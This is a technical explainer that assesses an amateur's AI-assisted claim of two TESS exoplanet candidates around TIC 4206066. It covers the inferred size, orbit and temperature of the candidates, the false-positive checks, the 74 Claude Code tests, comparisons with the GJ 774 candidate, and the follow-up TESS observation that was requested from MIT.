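The inner candidate's small size alone doesn't explain why the mission would miss it. NASA Exoplanet Archive's *TOI-4405 Overview* shows that in 2022 the TESS project listed a candidate only 1.36 times as wide as Earth, around a star more than four times as far away as TIC 4206066. But that candidate has a period of 1.09 days, and its star is near the ecliptic pole, where TESS's sectors overlap and it can watch a star for most of a year. TESS would have had hundreds of transits of that candidate, compared with 16 to 18 of the inner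 candidate at TIC 4206066 before Sector 98.

Other searches have also found planets that the main ones missed. A new analysis of TESS data found two planets and 179 other possible planets around stars that earlier searches had skipped, according to the Polish news report *Na starych dyskach były informacje o nieodkrytych planetach. Nikt ich nie zauważył* (Spider's Web, 2026).

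## The two candidates' inferred size, orbit and temperature

According to Wright, Rabtsevych calculates that the inner candidate is a little over 1.4 times as wide as Earth and has a surface temperature of about 1,000°F (540°C, or 810 K). Darth Sahara and PCWPlus both report that each dip lasts about two hours. None of the three sources gives the depth of the dips, the uncertainties in these figures, or the radius, mass and temperature that Rabtsevych used for the star. But the candidate's size, temperature and dip duration all depend on the star, so calculating them for stars of different sizes shows which kind of star fits the reported figures.

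Two assumed stellar radii, 0.85 and 0.68 times the Sun's, cover most of the plausible range. The larger fits Wright's description of a star a little smaller than the Sun, while the smaller is closer to that of the late K dwarf that the predicted temperature suggests.

The other properties come from real stars of nearly the same sizes. IPAC lists one with 0.859 of the Sun's radius and a temperature of 5,281 K, and another with 0.697 of the Sun's radius and a temperature of 4,360 K. Each has a known planet with a period of about 4.07 days. These planets orbit at 12.07 and 13.77 times their stars' radii, respectively, so by Kepler's third law the stars have about 0.90 and 0.71 of the Sun's mass.

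| Assumed star | Radius (Sun = 1) | Mass (Sun = 1) | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 0.85 | 0.90 | 5,280 K |
| Smaller | 0.68 | 0.70 | 4,360 K |

### Size

A planet 1.4 times as wide as Earth would block about 230 ppm of the larger star's light and about 360 ppm of the smaller star's.

TESS measures the depth of the dips, and the planet's size is calculated from that depth and the star's size. A depth of 230 ppm implies a planet 1.4 times as wide as Earth if the star has 0.85 of the Sun's radius, but only 1.12 times as wide if the star has 0.68. If the dips are instead 360 ppm deep and Rabtsevych assumed the smaller star, but the star is really the larger one, the planet is 1.75 times as wide as Earth. A planet of 1.12 Earth radii is very probably rocky, while many planets of 1.75 Earth radii have a thick layer of gas or water.

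If Rabtsevych used a sound catalogue radius for the star, the error in the planet's radius is much smaller. The catalogue's typical error of 5% in the star's radius produces a 5% error in the planet's. If an ordinary sector gives a signal-to-noise ratio of about 8, the 23 dips he counted would give about 14. The depth would then have an error of about 7%, which adds an error of a little under 4% to the planet's radius. Together, the two errors in the radius come to about 6%, which puts it between roughly 1.3 and 1.5 times Earth's.

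Real errors are often larger than this. For the candidate in GJ 774, NASA's automatic processing used the catalogue's figures for the star and gave a radius of 0.88 ± 0.21 times Earth's. Tripp got 0.70 ± 0.06 with better figures for the star and more data. Tripp knew the star's radius to 3%, and most of the remaining error comes from uncertainty about how much of the missing light belongs to each star in the pair.

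The darkening of a star towards its edge also affects the inferred size of a planet. In Tripp's fit, the planet's radius is 0.0181 of the star's, which would give a depth of 328 ppm on a uniformly bright disc. The modelled dip reaches 362 ppm because the planet crosses a part of the disc that is brighter than average. Using 362 ppm in the simple formula would overestimate the planet's radius by about 5%. A standard transit-fitting program corrects for this, but it is unclear from the press reports whether Rabtsevych used one.

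### Orbit and duration

The size of the orbit depends much less on the star. With distances in astronomical units (AU, the distance between Earth and the Sun), masses in units of the Sun's and periods in years, Kepler's third law is

(orbital radius)³ = star mass × period²

For a period of 3.18 days (0.00871 years), Kepler's third law gives an orbital distance of 0.041 AU, or about 6.1 million km, around the larger star and 0.038 AU around the smaller one. The smaller star has 22% less mass, but the distance is only 8% shorter because it depends on the cube root of the mass. Either way, the planet would be about ten times closer to its star than Mercury is to the Sun.

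These orbits are 10.3 times the radius of the larger star and 11.9 times the radius of the smaller one. A planet crossing the middle of the disc would take 2.4 hours in the first case and 2.1 hours in the second. The full formula also covers paths that miss the middle, as most do:

duration = (period / π) × (star radius / orbital radius) × √((1 + k)² − b²)

Here k is the planet's radius divided by the star's. The impact parameter, b, is the distance of the planet's path from the centre of the star's disc, as a fraction of the star's radius. A dip of exactly two hours requires b to be 0.55 for the larger star and 0.29 for the smaller one, both ordinary values.

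The reported duration fits either star but slightly favors the smaller. If "about two hours" means anything from 1¾ to 2¼ hours, a third of the possible paths across the larger star would produce it, compared with just over half of those across the smaller one. The duration counts against a star as small as GJ 774 A, the red dwarf that Tripp's candidate probably orbits. On a 3.18-day circular orbit around such a star, even a central crossing would last only about 1.4 hours.

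A more exact duration might not help much. In principle, the period and the shape of the transit together give the star's density. But Tripp's models fit the transit at GJ 774 about equally well with either of its two stars as the host, even though their densities differ by a factor of two (9.9 and 20.2 grams per cubic centimetre). The two stars assumed for TIC 4206066 differ in density by only about 50%.

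### Temperature

Astronomers usually quote an equilibrium temperature, at which a planet gives off as much heat as it absorbs from its star. The planet absorbs light over the area of a disc but gives off heat from its whole surface, which is four times as large. If the heat spreads evenly,

temperature = star temperature × √(star radius / (2 × orbital radius)) × (1 − reflectivity)^¼

with the temperatures in kelvin. The reflectivity is the fraction of starlight that the planet sends back into space. Tripp's candidate makes a convenient check. Its star is at 3,552 K and its orbit is 21.1 times the star's radius, so with a reflectivity of zero the formula gives 547 K. Tripp, making the same assumptions, lists 548 K.

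The inner candidate at TIC 4206066 would be about 1,160 K (1,630°F) around the larger star and 890 K (1,150°F) around the smaller one if it reflected no light. Both temperatures are higher than the 810 K that Rabtsevych predicts. A reflectivity of 0.3, which is roughly Earth's and a common default in such calculations, lowers them to 1,060 K and 820 K.

The last of these is 1,010°F, almost exactly his figure. To be that cool around the larger star, the planet would have to reflect about 76% of the light, which nobody would normally assume for an unknown planet. The simplest explanation is that Rabtsevych, or one of his AI tools, used a star of roughly 0.68 solar radii and the default reflectivity. In that case, the dips should be about 360 ppm deep, and Wright's "a little smaller" loosely describes a star about a third narrower than the Sun. This shows only which star the calculation probably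 used, and that star could be the wrong one.

The surface could be far from 1,000°F even if the calculation is right. A planet this close to its star almost certainly keeps one side permanently facing it, as the Moon does with Earth. Without an atmosphere to spread the heat, the point directly beneath the star would be √2 times the equilibrium temperature in kelvin, or about 1,600°F for an equilibrium temperature of 1,000°F, and the night side would be extremely cold.

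A thick atmosphere evens out the temperatures of the two sides but can also trap heat. Venus has an equilibrium temperature of about −44°C because its clouds reflect most sunlight, but its surface is about 464°C because its carbon dioxide traps heat. If the inner candidate has a similar atmosphere, its surface would be much hotter than Rabtsevych predicted.

### The 11.13-day candidate

The outer candidate's radius cannot be calculated without a published transit depth. Its period is still enough to compare its orbit, temperature and transit duration with the inner candidate's, whatever the star's properties. The period is 3.5 times as long, so the orbit is 3.5^⅔, or 2.3, times as wide. Equilibrium temperature falls with the square root of the distance, so the outer candidate's is 34% lower if both have the same reflectivity. The outer candidate also moves more slowly, so a transit along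 a similar path across the star takes about 1.5 times as long, or three hours if the inner candidate takes two.

| | Inner, larger star | Inner, smaller star | Outer, larger star | Outer, smaller star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orbital radius | 0.041 AU | 0.038 AU | 0.094 AU | 0.087 AU |
| Starlight received (Earth = 1) | 300 | 107 | 57 | 20 |
| Temperature, reflectivity 0 | 1,160 K | 890 K | 760 K | 590 K |
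| Temperature, reflectivity 0.3 | 1,060 K | 820 K | 700 K | 540 K |
| Longest possible transit | 2.4 hours | 2.1 hours | 3.6 hours | 3.2 hours |

The transit times assume circular orbits and a planet of 1.4 Earth radii. If Rabtsevych's figure of 1,000°F for the inner candidate is right, the outer one would be about 500°F (260°C) under the same assumptions.

The outer candidate spends less time in front of the star, so for dips of equal depth, its signal-to-noise ratio is about 66% of the inner candidate's.

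For the outer candidate's signal to be as strong as the inner one's, its dips would have to be about 1.5 times as deep, which means a planet with a radius of about 1.7 Earth radii. A larger planet should have produced the stronger signal of the two, so this is a rough upper limit. If Rabtsevych's doubts reflect the strength of the signal, the planet is probably smaller. If the signal reaches the usual threshold of 7.1, the planet can't be much smaller than 1.2 Earth radii. Both limits assume that his figure of 1.4 Earth radii for the inner candidate is right and that the noise is about the same during both sets of dips.

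Having few transits also makes the signal less reliable, because a single glitch can dominate the average. If a glitch removes 500 ppm of the light at one of the predicted times in an ordinary sector, and nothing happens at the others, the average depth over two transits is 250 ppm, which looks like a reasonable small planet. Over eight transits it is about 60 ppm, which would attract little notice. The three seasons that Rabtsevych used should contain nine to eleven transits of the outer candidate, about half of them in Sector 98.

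The duration of the outer dips would be a useful check. Planets around the same star usually orbit in nearly the same plane. If these two orbits have exactly the same tilt, the outer planet crosses the star's disc 2.3 times as far from its centre as the inner planet does. Around the smaller star, a two-hour inner transit has an impact parameter of 0.29, so the outer planet's would be 0.66 and its transit would last about 2.4 hours instead of three.

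Around the larger star, the inner planet's impact parameter is 0.55. If the outer planet orbited in the same plane, its impact parameter would be 1.27 and it would miss the star. It could transit only if the two orbits were tilted by at least 0.6 degrees relative to each other. Tilts of a degree or two are common in systems with several transiting planets, so this isn't a serious objection.

### Is the second signal left over from the first?

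Wright gives rounded periods, so their true ratio could be anywhere from 3.493 to 3.507. If it is exactly 3.5, the second signal could come from the inner candidate's dips, which the search may not have fully removed.

Because two 11.13-day cycles contain seven 3.18-day cycles, folding a remnant of the first signal at 11.13 days would produce seven dips, spaced 1.59 days apart, where a real outer planet would produce one. Each dip would be only half as deep as the remnant itself, because a 3.18-day transit falls at that point only on every second 11.13-day cycle. Rabtsevych could check this in a few minutes by comparing alternate dips at 11.13 days, since every second one will be missing if the signal is a remnant.

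A remnant would also be very weak at this period. The depth is halved, and a fold at 11.13 days contains only two-sevenths as many cycles as one at 3.18 days, so the signal-to-noise ratio falls to

0.5 × √(2/7) = 0.27

of its value at the original period. If the whole inner signal has a ratio of about 14, as estimated from the 23 dips, it would reach only about 4 at 11.13 days even if the search had removed none of it. It would also produce much stronger peaks at 3.18, 6.36 and 9.54 days, which a search should pick out first.

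This makes a simple remnant an unlikely explanation for the second signal if its signal-to-noise ratio is near the usual threshold of 7.1. But if the ratio is closer to 4 or 5, a remnant plus a little noise could account for the signal, and Rabtsevych has good reason to doubt it.

More exact periods would help to show whether the outer signal is a remnant of the inner one. The outer candidate would have completed about 230 orbits between the 2018 data and Sector 98. If the true period ratio is 3.501 instead of 3.500, the outer dips would have shifted by about 18 hours relative to the inner ones over that time. A remnant can't drift like that, because its timing is fixed by the signal that produced it. Tripp's data cover a similar span and give a period with an error of 0.00001 days. Even errors ten times larger would give the ratio for TIC 4206066 to within about 0.0001.

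A period ratio that stayed at 3.5000 would be suspicious. Gravity does lock some pairs of planets into simple ratios, but the effect is strongest when the two whole numbers differ by one, as in 2:1 or 3:2. In 7:2 they differ by five, and the pull between two small planets on nearly circular orbits would be far too weak to hold them in that ratio. If both planets are real, the match is most likely due to chance, which would rarely produce agreement to four decimal places.

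### Mass, composition and atmosphere

A transit shows how much light a planet blocks but not its mass. In standard models of planetary interiors, a planet of 1.4 Earth radii has about 3.5 times Earth's mass if it has Earth's mix of rock and iron, nearly 5 times if it has a large iron core like Mercury's, and about 1.5 times if it is half water. Tripp gives the GJ 774 candidate a mass of 0.34 times Earth's, but calculates it from the radius by assuming an Earth-like composition and labels it "predicted, not measured".

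TESS also cannot detect an atmosphere around a planet this small. An opaque layer 100 km thick around the inner candidate would deepen a 230 ppm dip by only about 5 ppm, and a 1% error in the star's radius would change the planet's calculated size by nearly as much as that layer would.

Its size and temperature make some kinds of planet more likely than others. Benjamin Fulton and colleagues showed in 2017 that planets between about 1.5 and 2 Earth radii are scarce on orbits shorter than 100 days. Smaller planets are mostly rocky, while most larger ones have a thick envelope of hydrogen or a large share of water. The usual explanation is that the star's radiation or the planet's own internal heat strips thin envelopes from close-in planets, leaving bare cores.

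If the inner candidate has a radius of 1.4 Earth radii and receives at least 100 times as much starlight as Earth, it would most probably be rocky. But this depends on the star, because a planet of 1.75 Earth radii would be in the middle of the radius gap.

Together, the two candidates might resemble the system around TOI-4405. This star nearly matches the smaller assumed star, with 0.69 times the Sun's radius and a temperature of 4,361 K. In addition to its candidate of 1.36 Earth radii, it has a confirmed planet of 2.56 Earth radii with a period of 5.92 days, according to the NASA Exoplanet Archive. The archive also lists a confirmed planet of 2.15 Earth radii with a period of 9.1 days around TIC 206466666, a star of about the same size.

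The outer candidate at TIC 4206066 is probably smaller than either of those confirmed planets. A planet of 2.15 Earth radii would dim the smaller assumed star by about 840 ppm and produce a signal about 1.6 times as strong as the inner candidate's. If the outer candidate is 1.2 to 1.7 times as wide as Earth, it could well be rocky too, but it might also have kept some gas because it receives only about a fifth as much starlight as the inner one.

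Rocky planets of this size can differ greatly. In 2019 Laura Kreidberg and colleagues used the Spitzer Space Telescope to measure the day side of LHS 3844 b, which is 1.3 times as wide as Earth, at about 1,040 K. They detected no heat from the night side, as expected for bare rock with little or no atmosphere. TOI-561 b is about 1.4 times as wide as Earth and much hotter. In 2025 Johanna Teske and colleagues used the James Webb Space Telescope to measure its day side at about 1,800°C, roughly 900 degrees cooler than bare rock should be. They concluded that it probably has a thick atmosphere.

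## What else could cause the dips, and how far the tests exclude it

Noise, the telescope, the star itself or a second star can all produce repeating dips. According to Wright, Rabtsevych accepts that something other than a planet may be dimming TIC 4206066, and he ran 74 tests with Claude Code to try to disprove his own hypothesis. The press coverage describes only one of these tests. The published period and duration, together with the estimated depth of 230 to 360 ppm, make some of the alternatives unlikely. Testing the others requires measurements that the coverage does not give.

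### Noise

A large search gives noise many chances to imitate a planet. Because the boxes overlap, the millions tried on each star may amount to only about 100,000 independent trials, but a search of 126,000 stars would still make

126,000 × 100,000 = 12.6 billion trials

A single trial in ideal noise, which follows a bell curve exactly, has a 4 in 100 billion chance of exceeding 6.5 standard deviations. The whole search should then produce about 0.5 such signals by chance. At NASA's threshold of 7.1, the expected number is about 0.01. At 5, the usual standard for announcing a new particle, it is 3,600.

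Real noise is worse. Measurements taken close together share the same drifts, so averaging them reduces the scatter less than the formula assumes. The last column of this table shows what happens if the true scatter over a two-hour dip is 1.5 times the assumed value:

| Calculated signal-to-noise | Expected by chance, ideal noise | Expected by chance, noise 1.5 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | 0.5 | 92,000 |
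| 7.1 | 0.01 | 14,000 |
| 10 | Practically zero | 0.2 |
| 12 | Practically zero | 0.00001 |

If the inner candidate is real and TESS performed as designed, its estimated signal-to-noise ratio in Sector 98 is almost 12. A signal that strong would stand out even against the larger noise, but the coverage does not include the measured ratio.

It is better to measure how often a particular star's noise produces a signal like a planet's. For GJ 774, Tripp removed the transits from the light curve, shifted each sector's data in time, sometimes reversed them, and repeated the search. This keeps most of the noise but destroys any repeating signal. In 100 scrambled versions, the strongest false signal had a ratio of 11.85, compared with 13.4 for the signal in the original data. A true false-alarm rate of about 3% could still produce no failures in 100 tries, so Tripp sets an upper limit of 0.03 on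 the false-alarm probability. NASA's software had calculated a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, which Tripp considers too low for noise that drifts.

The detection threshold for the 11.13-day signal can be lower in one respect. Rabtsevych had already chosen the star when he found the signal, so only the 100,000 trials on that star count. Ideal noise would have about a 3% chance of producing a signal of 5 standard deviations somewhere in those trials. Noise 1.5 times as large would produce about 40 such signals.

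### The telescope and the star itself

Some disturbances in TESS data repeat at regular intervals. Scattered light from Earth and the Moon rises and falls with the telescope's 13.7-day orbit. TESS also fires its thrusters to slow the wheels that keep it pointed, which jolts the images. In 2018 it did this roughly every three days, close enough to the 3.18-day period to be worth checking.

Faults like these affect many stars at once. Wanderers found that many of the 301 single dips in its pilot search occurred at the same moment on many stars. Tripp checked 120 neighbours of GJ 774 during that star's transits and found no dimming. Tripp also found that no thruster firing coincided with a transit and that pointing errors could account for at most 10 ppm. Rabtsevych could run the same checks on TIC 4206066. The match across three observing seasons is already evidence against thruster firings,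 which would have to stay in step with a 3.18-day cycle for seven years.

Starspots fit the dips even less well. A spot takes about half of the star's rotation to cross the visible disc, so it makes the star's brightness rise and fall smoothly over days. The reported dips last only two hours of a 76-hour cycle. Spots on a Sun-like star also fade within weeks or months, and new ones appear at other longitudes, so the dips they caused would not stay regular.

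A standard check called SWEET fits a smooth wave at the candidate's period to see whether ordinary variability could explain the signal. Tripp ran it with exoVetter, a free Python package. The package calculates measures and draws plots for judging possible transits (Cowing, 2026, *ExoVetter and a TESS Exoplanet Transit Search of Kepler Stars*).

The Wanderers pilot attributed 17 of its 23 strong repeating signals to pulsating stars and three to faults in the data. The other three were an eclipsing binary, a set of inconsistent dips, and light from a neighbouring star. The lack of planets among them is a small reason for caution about any new signal. With only 23 signals, the project could plausibly have found no planets even if up to about 12% of such signals were planets. Wanderers also excluded known planets from its count, and it searched a part of the sky that TESS observes for longest,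 where earlier searches had the best chance of finding the planets first. A star like TIC 4206066 should not pulsate strongly enough to cause the dips, but a neighbouring star in the same pixels could.

### An eclipsing binary at the target

If TIC 4206066 were itself an eclipsing binary, the dips should normally be far deeper. Even one of the smallest ordinary stars, about a tenth as wide as the Sun, would block about 1.4% (14,000 ppm) of the light from a star with 0.85 times the Sun's radius if it passed fully in front.

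A companion that only grazes the star's edge could cause a 230 ppm dip, but the dip would be short. A companion with a fifth of the Sun's radius and mass would have to barely overlap the star's disc to block so little light, and the eclipse would last about half an hour. Two equal stars orbiting every 6.36 days, with an eclipse every 3.18 days, would give dips of roughly 40 minutes. The reported duration of two hours, if correct, therefore nearly excludes a grazing binary at the target.

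A white dwarf, the dense remains of a dead star, could also cause the dips, because a typical one is only about 1.4 times as wide as Earth. Its gravity would focus some of the star's light towards us during the crossing and cancel more than half of the dip. It would also stretch the star slightly, making its brightness rise and fall by nearly 1,000 ppm twice per orbit. This variation should be obvious in the original data, but the filters that flatten a light curve before a search can remove it, so someone has to check the unfiltered data.

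Astronomers also use three checks on the dips themselves, all of which get weaker as the signal gets shallower.

The odd-even check compares the depths of alternate dips. In a binary with two different stars, the stars eclipse each other in turn, and the two eclipses usually differ in depth. A search program may treat both as the same event and report half the true period. Tripp measured 353 ± 39 ppm for the odd dips at GJ 774 and 359 ± 42 ppm for the even ones, as expected for a planet. If the 23 dips at TIC 4206066 have the estimated combined signal-to-noise ratio of 14, the same comparison would reliably detect a difference of about 40% but could miss one of 20%.

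The secondary-eclipse check is a search for a second, shallower dip when the companion passes behind the star, which on a circular orbit happens half a period after the main dip. A companion star gives off its own light, so the total drops when it is hidden. A planet of 1.4 Earth radii this close to TIC 4206066 would reflect at most about 2 ppm of the starlight, far too little for TESS to detect. A clear secondary dip would rule out a small planet. The absence of one is weaker evidence, because a secondary eclipse less than a fifth as deep as the main one could go unnoticed with an error of about 16 ppm.

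The third check is the shape of the dip. A small planet moves onto the star's disc quickly, so its dip has steep sides and a nearly flat bottom. The inner candidate would take about two minutes if it crossed the centre of the disc, while an object 30% as wide as its star would take almost half an hour. But noise blurs the difference. Tripp found that the GJ 774 data fit almost equally well with any ratio of widths from 0.02 to 0.32, once the model allowed for extra light from another star. The inner candidate's signal is probably about as strong, so its shape is also unlikely to narrow the ratio much.

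### A fainter binary in the same pixels

A binary whose light mixes with the target's is much harder to exclude, because its eclipses can easily last two hours. A neighbour that goes completely dark could cause a 230 ppm dip even if it were 9.1 magnitudes (about 4,300 times) fainter than the target.

Many fields contain neighbouring stars that could cause such dips. *Statistical Validation and Photometric Characterization of the Hot Jupiter Candidate TOI 7475.01* (2026) reports 28 other sources within 2.5 arcminutes of TOI 7475. At that density, a block of nine TESS pixels would contain one or two sources besides the target. The density around TIC 4206066 may be quite different.

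The main check is to locate the source of the dimming. Software subtracts an image taken during the dips from one taken outside them, which leaves a bright spot at the source's position. It then compares the spot's centre, or centroid, with the target's position. It can also measure the centre of all the light directly, but that centre barely moves during a dip. A 230 ppm dip from a neighbour 21 arcseconds away would shift it by 0.005 arcseconds, less than a four-thousandth of a pixel.

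A report by the TESS Science Processing Operations Center (2023) on another candidate, TOI 260.01, shows how precise the subtraction method can be. The missing light was 5.85 arcseconds, or 2.14 standard deviations, from the star's catalogue position. This counts as agreement, but the uncertainty is about 2.7 arcseconds, so a neighbour a few arcseconds away would probably pass the test too.

Centroid measurements can also be wrong. For GJ 774, NASA's combined measurement placed the missing light 10.8 arcseconds from the brighter star, where no star is bright enough to explain it. That position was about four standard deviations from each star in the pair. Tripp concluded that the centroids were unreliable and left them out of the main calculation.

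Astronomers can check whether a dip comes from a neighbouring star by measuring it again in larger and smaller groups of pixels. A dip from a neighbour usually deepens as the group takes in more of the neighbour's light. They can also compare the dip's period with those of known variable stars nearby, because light from a very bright binary can spread or reflect across the detector and contaminate a star many pixels away. Tripp found no match among 2,160 variable stars, binaries and planet candidates.

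Gaia should list nearly all the neighbours beyond about one arcsecond that could cause the dips, so anyone could examine them individually. At the density of stars around TOI 7475, the chance of an unrelated star lying within an arcsecond is about 1 in 800, and only about one star in a hundred is an eclipsing binary. Roughly one Sun-like star in 250 has a small transiting planet with a period under six days. Transiting planets like the inner candidate should therefore be hundreds of times more common than unrelated binaries hidden this close to a star.

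A binary that orbits the target is harder to rule out because it moves with the target and may never separate from it in old photographs. However, it must still produce a dip that matches the data. Tripp simulated 130,000 arrangements in which GJ 774's fainter star had an eclipsing companion. Hardly any resembled the data, and the final probability of this scenario was below one in ten million. That figure applies only to GJ 774, where Tripp could narrow the possibilities using Gaia's velocity measurements and the companion's faintness. Nobody has published a similar calculation for TIC 4206066.

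### A planet around a companion star

The dips could also come from a real planet that is larger than it seems because an unseen second star adds to the measured light. If that star is a twin of TIC 4206066, half of the light comes from a star that is not dimming, and the planet would be twice as wide as Earth instead of 1.4 times, whichever star it orbits. If the planet orbits a red dwarf that provides 5% of the light and has 0.4 times the Sun's radius, it would be about three times as wide as Earth and almost certainly not a bare rock.

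If the planet orbits a companion star instead of the target, the odd-even and secondary-eclipse checks cannot show this, because the dips still come from a real planet and have the timing expected of one. The only evidence comes from where the light is lost, the detailed shape of the dip and what astronomers can learn about the companion. To find a companion within about an arcsecond of the target, they need high-resolution images from the ground, unless it disturbs the target enough for Gaia to detect.

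### The 74 tests

Wright describes one test, in which Rabtsevych gave Claude Code the data from two of the three observing seasons and asked it to predict when the star would dim in the third. He hid each season in turn, and the predictions were correct in all three cases. PCWPlus also reports correct predictions for deliberately hidden data. Neither source lists the other 73 tests.

The prediction is simple in principle. The program measures the time of the dips in two seasons, works out how many whole orbits separate them, and divides to get an accurate period. It then counts forwards or backwards to the hidden season. If each season gives the time to within 10 minutes, the predictions have these errors:

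| Hidden season | Typical error of the prediction |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 15 minutes |
| 2020 | 8 minutes |
| 2025–26 | 43 minutes |

A planet whose dips last two hours should easily pass this test. A dip caused by noise would have only about a 3% chance of falling within an hour of the predicted time.

But the three correct predictions are mostly one test repeated. On a graph of dip time against orbit number, the three seasons are three points, and a planet's points lie on a straight line. Any two points define a line, and the third tests it, whichever one is hidden. Each season's brightness measurements do have their own noise, so the test is stronger if the dip is clearly visible in every season.

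The 2025–26 season is also not an independent test of whether the dips exist. Rabtsevych chose this star out of 126,000 because the Sector 98 data contained a promising signal, so finding the signal there when that season is hidden is unsurprising. The older seasons are better tests, and 2018 is the best because the other two seasons predict its dips to within minutes, leaving little freedom to search for a good match.

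The strength of this evidence depends on how many stars Rabtsevych checked in the 2018 data. A dip of four standard deviations at one predicted time has a probability of about 1 in 30,000 in ideal noise. If he checked only this star, such a dip is strong evidence against noise. If he checked 1,450 stars, roughly the number of repeating signals that the Wanderers rate would imply, the chance that noise would produce at least one such dip rises to about 5%. A real planet should produce a signal well above four standard deviations, since the estimated signal-to-noise ratio for an ordinary sector is about 8.

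Tripp explicitly corrects for the number of candidates considered. The GJ 774 candidate was the strongest of five that Tripp's AI system examined closely, out of 379 that had passed automatic cuts. None of 100,000 scrambled versions of the 2026 data had a dip as deep as the real one, which puts the chance of a false match below 0.00003. Multiplying this limit by five gives 0.00015, and multiplying it by all 379 gives about 0.012. The 2026 data were a fair test because they were not used to choose the candidate. They also gave a depth of 304 ppm, compared with 365 ppm overall. Tripp expects some drop because a search tends to pick signals when noise has made them look deeper. The depth at TIC 4206066 in Sector 98 may be too high for the same reason.

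Wright does not say how close the predictions had to be, or whether Claude Code could see earlier results that included the hidden season. A period calculated from all three seasons would already depend on the dips the test was meant to predict. Even a perfect test would not rule out an eclipsing binary.

The number 74 means little without a list of the tests, because many tests on one set of measurements share the same noise and assumptions and so tend to pass or fail together. For example, ten ways of removing slow trends might all give the same dip because they use light from the same contaminated pixels. If the tests were independent and each wrongly rejected a real planet 5% of the time, a real planet would fail three or four of the 74 on average and have only a 2% chance of passing them all. Wright does not report how many the candidate passed.

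Wanderers tested how well AI agents judge such signals by giving three models 100 TESS signals whose causes were known, after setting the scoring rules and sealing the answers. Working alone, the models were right 83 to 86% of the time, below the standard the project had set. An existing automatic program scored 80%. Two models, with a stronger one to settle their disagreements, scored 93%, a result the project wants to confirm on new signals.

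An accuracy of 85% is less reassuring when planets are rare. Suppose one signal in 20 is a planet and the agent is equally accurate on planets and impostors. Of 1,000 signals, it would approve about 43 of the 50 planets and 143 of the 950 impostors, so fewer than a quarter of its approvals would be right. Rabtsevych's many rounds of testing may well have been more accurate than a single verdict, but he chose the tests and judged the results himself. As far as the coverage shows, he didn't use a set of known answers kept hidden during testing.

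### TRICERATOPS and the example of GJ 774

Astronomers often use TRICERATOPS, a free program for TESS candidates, to compare the remaining explanations. It starts with the folded light curve, the pixels used to make it, and a catalogue of the target and nearby stars. It calculates how much light each star contributes and discards those too faint to cause the dip. For each remaining star, it simulates many planets and eclipsing binaries, including some with unseen companions, and compares their dips with the data.

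The false-positive probability is the total probability of every explanation except a planet orbiting the target. A second probability includes only explanations involving known neighbouring stars. To validate a planet, Gomez Barrientos, Greklek-McKeon and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of TESS Planet Candidates with Multi-Color Transit Photometry and TRICERATOPS+*, required the first to be below 1.5% and the second below 0.1%. They examined 14 candidates and newly validated six planets using TRICERATOPS+, an improved version of TRICERATOPS that also accepts transits observed from the ground in different colours. These observations help because a planet blocks nearly the same share of light in every colour, while the depth of an eclipse in a pair of stars with different temperatures usually varies with colour.

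The paper on TOI 7475.01 reports a false-positive probability of effectively zero after 20 runs. That candidate is a hot Jupiter, a giant planet close to its star, and such planets cause dips tens of times deeper than those of the inner candidate. The 20 runs show that random variation between them is small, but they all share the same assumptions. Giant candidates, unlike small ones, could also be brown dwarfs or very small stars, which can be as wide as Jupiter.

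Tripp's result for GJ 774 is a closer comparison. Like Rabtsevych, Tripp has no training in astronomy and relied on AI, in this case an agent system called Hark that chose the targets, did the analysis and wrote the paper. Tripp has not independently checked the work but has published the code and data so that others can. TRICERATOPS gave these probabilities:

| Explanation for the dips at GJ 774 | Probability |
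|---|---|
| Planet orbiting the brighter star | 0.526 |
| The same, with extra light from a background star | 0.164 |
| The same, with extra light from an unseen companion | 0.049 |
| Planet orbiting an unseen companion of the brighter star | 0.043 |
| Planet orbiting the known fainter star | 0.214 |
| Any eclipsing binary | 0.005 |

The last three rows add up to the false-positive probability of 0.26, about 17 times the limit for validation. This result depends on how common each arrangement is assumed to be. When Tripp raised or lowered the assumed rates by up to a factor of three, the probability ranged from 0.08 to 0.55. TRICERATOPS also assumes that the signal comes from the sky, so it cannot rule out noise or the telescope as the cause.

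The coverage of TIC 4206066 gives no false-positive probability, from TRICERATOPS or any other program. Rabtsevych could calculate one from public data. It might be much lower than Tripp's if the star has no close companion, because a bright neighbour less than a pixel away is an unusually difficult case. The 11.13-day signal could also strengthen the case for planets. Jack Lissauer and colleagues showed with Kepler data in 2012 that false positives rarely occur twice at the same star, so stars with two or more good candidates usually have real planets. But this argument applies only if both candidates are good, and Rabtsevych has doubts about the second.

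## The forecast for November 2026 and the new TESS observation

Old measurements provide only a limited test of the signal, because Rabtsevych used some of them to pick the star. He therefore asked MIT for new ones. Wright reports that MIT agreed to have TESS measure the star every two minutes from 31 October to 26 November 2026, and that in early October Rabtsevych published the times of the expected dips.

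### The request to MIT

MIT reserves some of TESS's fast measurements for Director's Discretionary Targets, which people can propose outside NASA's regular competition for observations. The mission's lead scientist, the operations team and an expert chosen by the lead scientist review each proposal, and MIT checks that the star will fall on one of the detectors. Proposals are normally due six weeks before a sector begins (19 September for Sector 110), but MIT accepts some up to two weeks before. Rabtsevych did his two-week search in September, so he may have needed the later deadline.

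MIT lists his proposal as number 100, and its title calls TIC 4206066 "a nearby K-dwarf". K dwarfs have temperatures of roughly 3,900 to 5,300 K. If the label is right, the star could still have either 0.68 or 0.85 of the Sun's radius, but it is not a G dwarf like the Sun.

The approval is little indication of how convincing the candidate is. MIT can accept up to 500 two-minute targets per sector through this programme, but the eight two-minute proposals active in late November covered only nine stars. The TESS Users Committee (2026), a group of scientists that advises the mission, describes the programme as "regularly undersubscribed". At least six of the seven proposals numbered after Rabtsevych's also concern planet candidates. He told Wright that people began searching TESS data after seeing his X post, and some of these proposals may be theirs.

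The star lay in a field that TESS was already scheduled to observe. NASA's *D.3C(S) TESS General Investigator* (2025), a planning document from July 2025, more than a year before he began his search, gives the same dates for Sector 110. It puts the centre of the field about 25 arcseconds, or roughly one TESS pixel, from the position that MIT later published. Some coverage suggests that the telescope was pointed for him. *Grâce à Claude Code, cet internaute affirme avoir trouvé une planète* (Coirault, 2026), a French news report, says that NASA gave him an observing slot on TESS. PCWPlus is more accurate in saying that the star was added to the telescope's target list.

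The TESS mission has changed its observing plan for a single object before, to observe the interstellar comet 3I/ATLAS. The TESS Users Committee wants any further change of this kind to require strong justification.

Even without the request, TESS would have recorded the star in its full-frame images every 200 seconds. That gives 36 measurements during a two-hour dip, compared with 60 at the two-minute rate.

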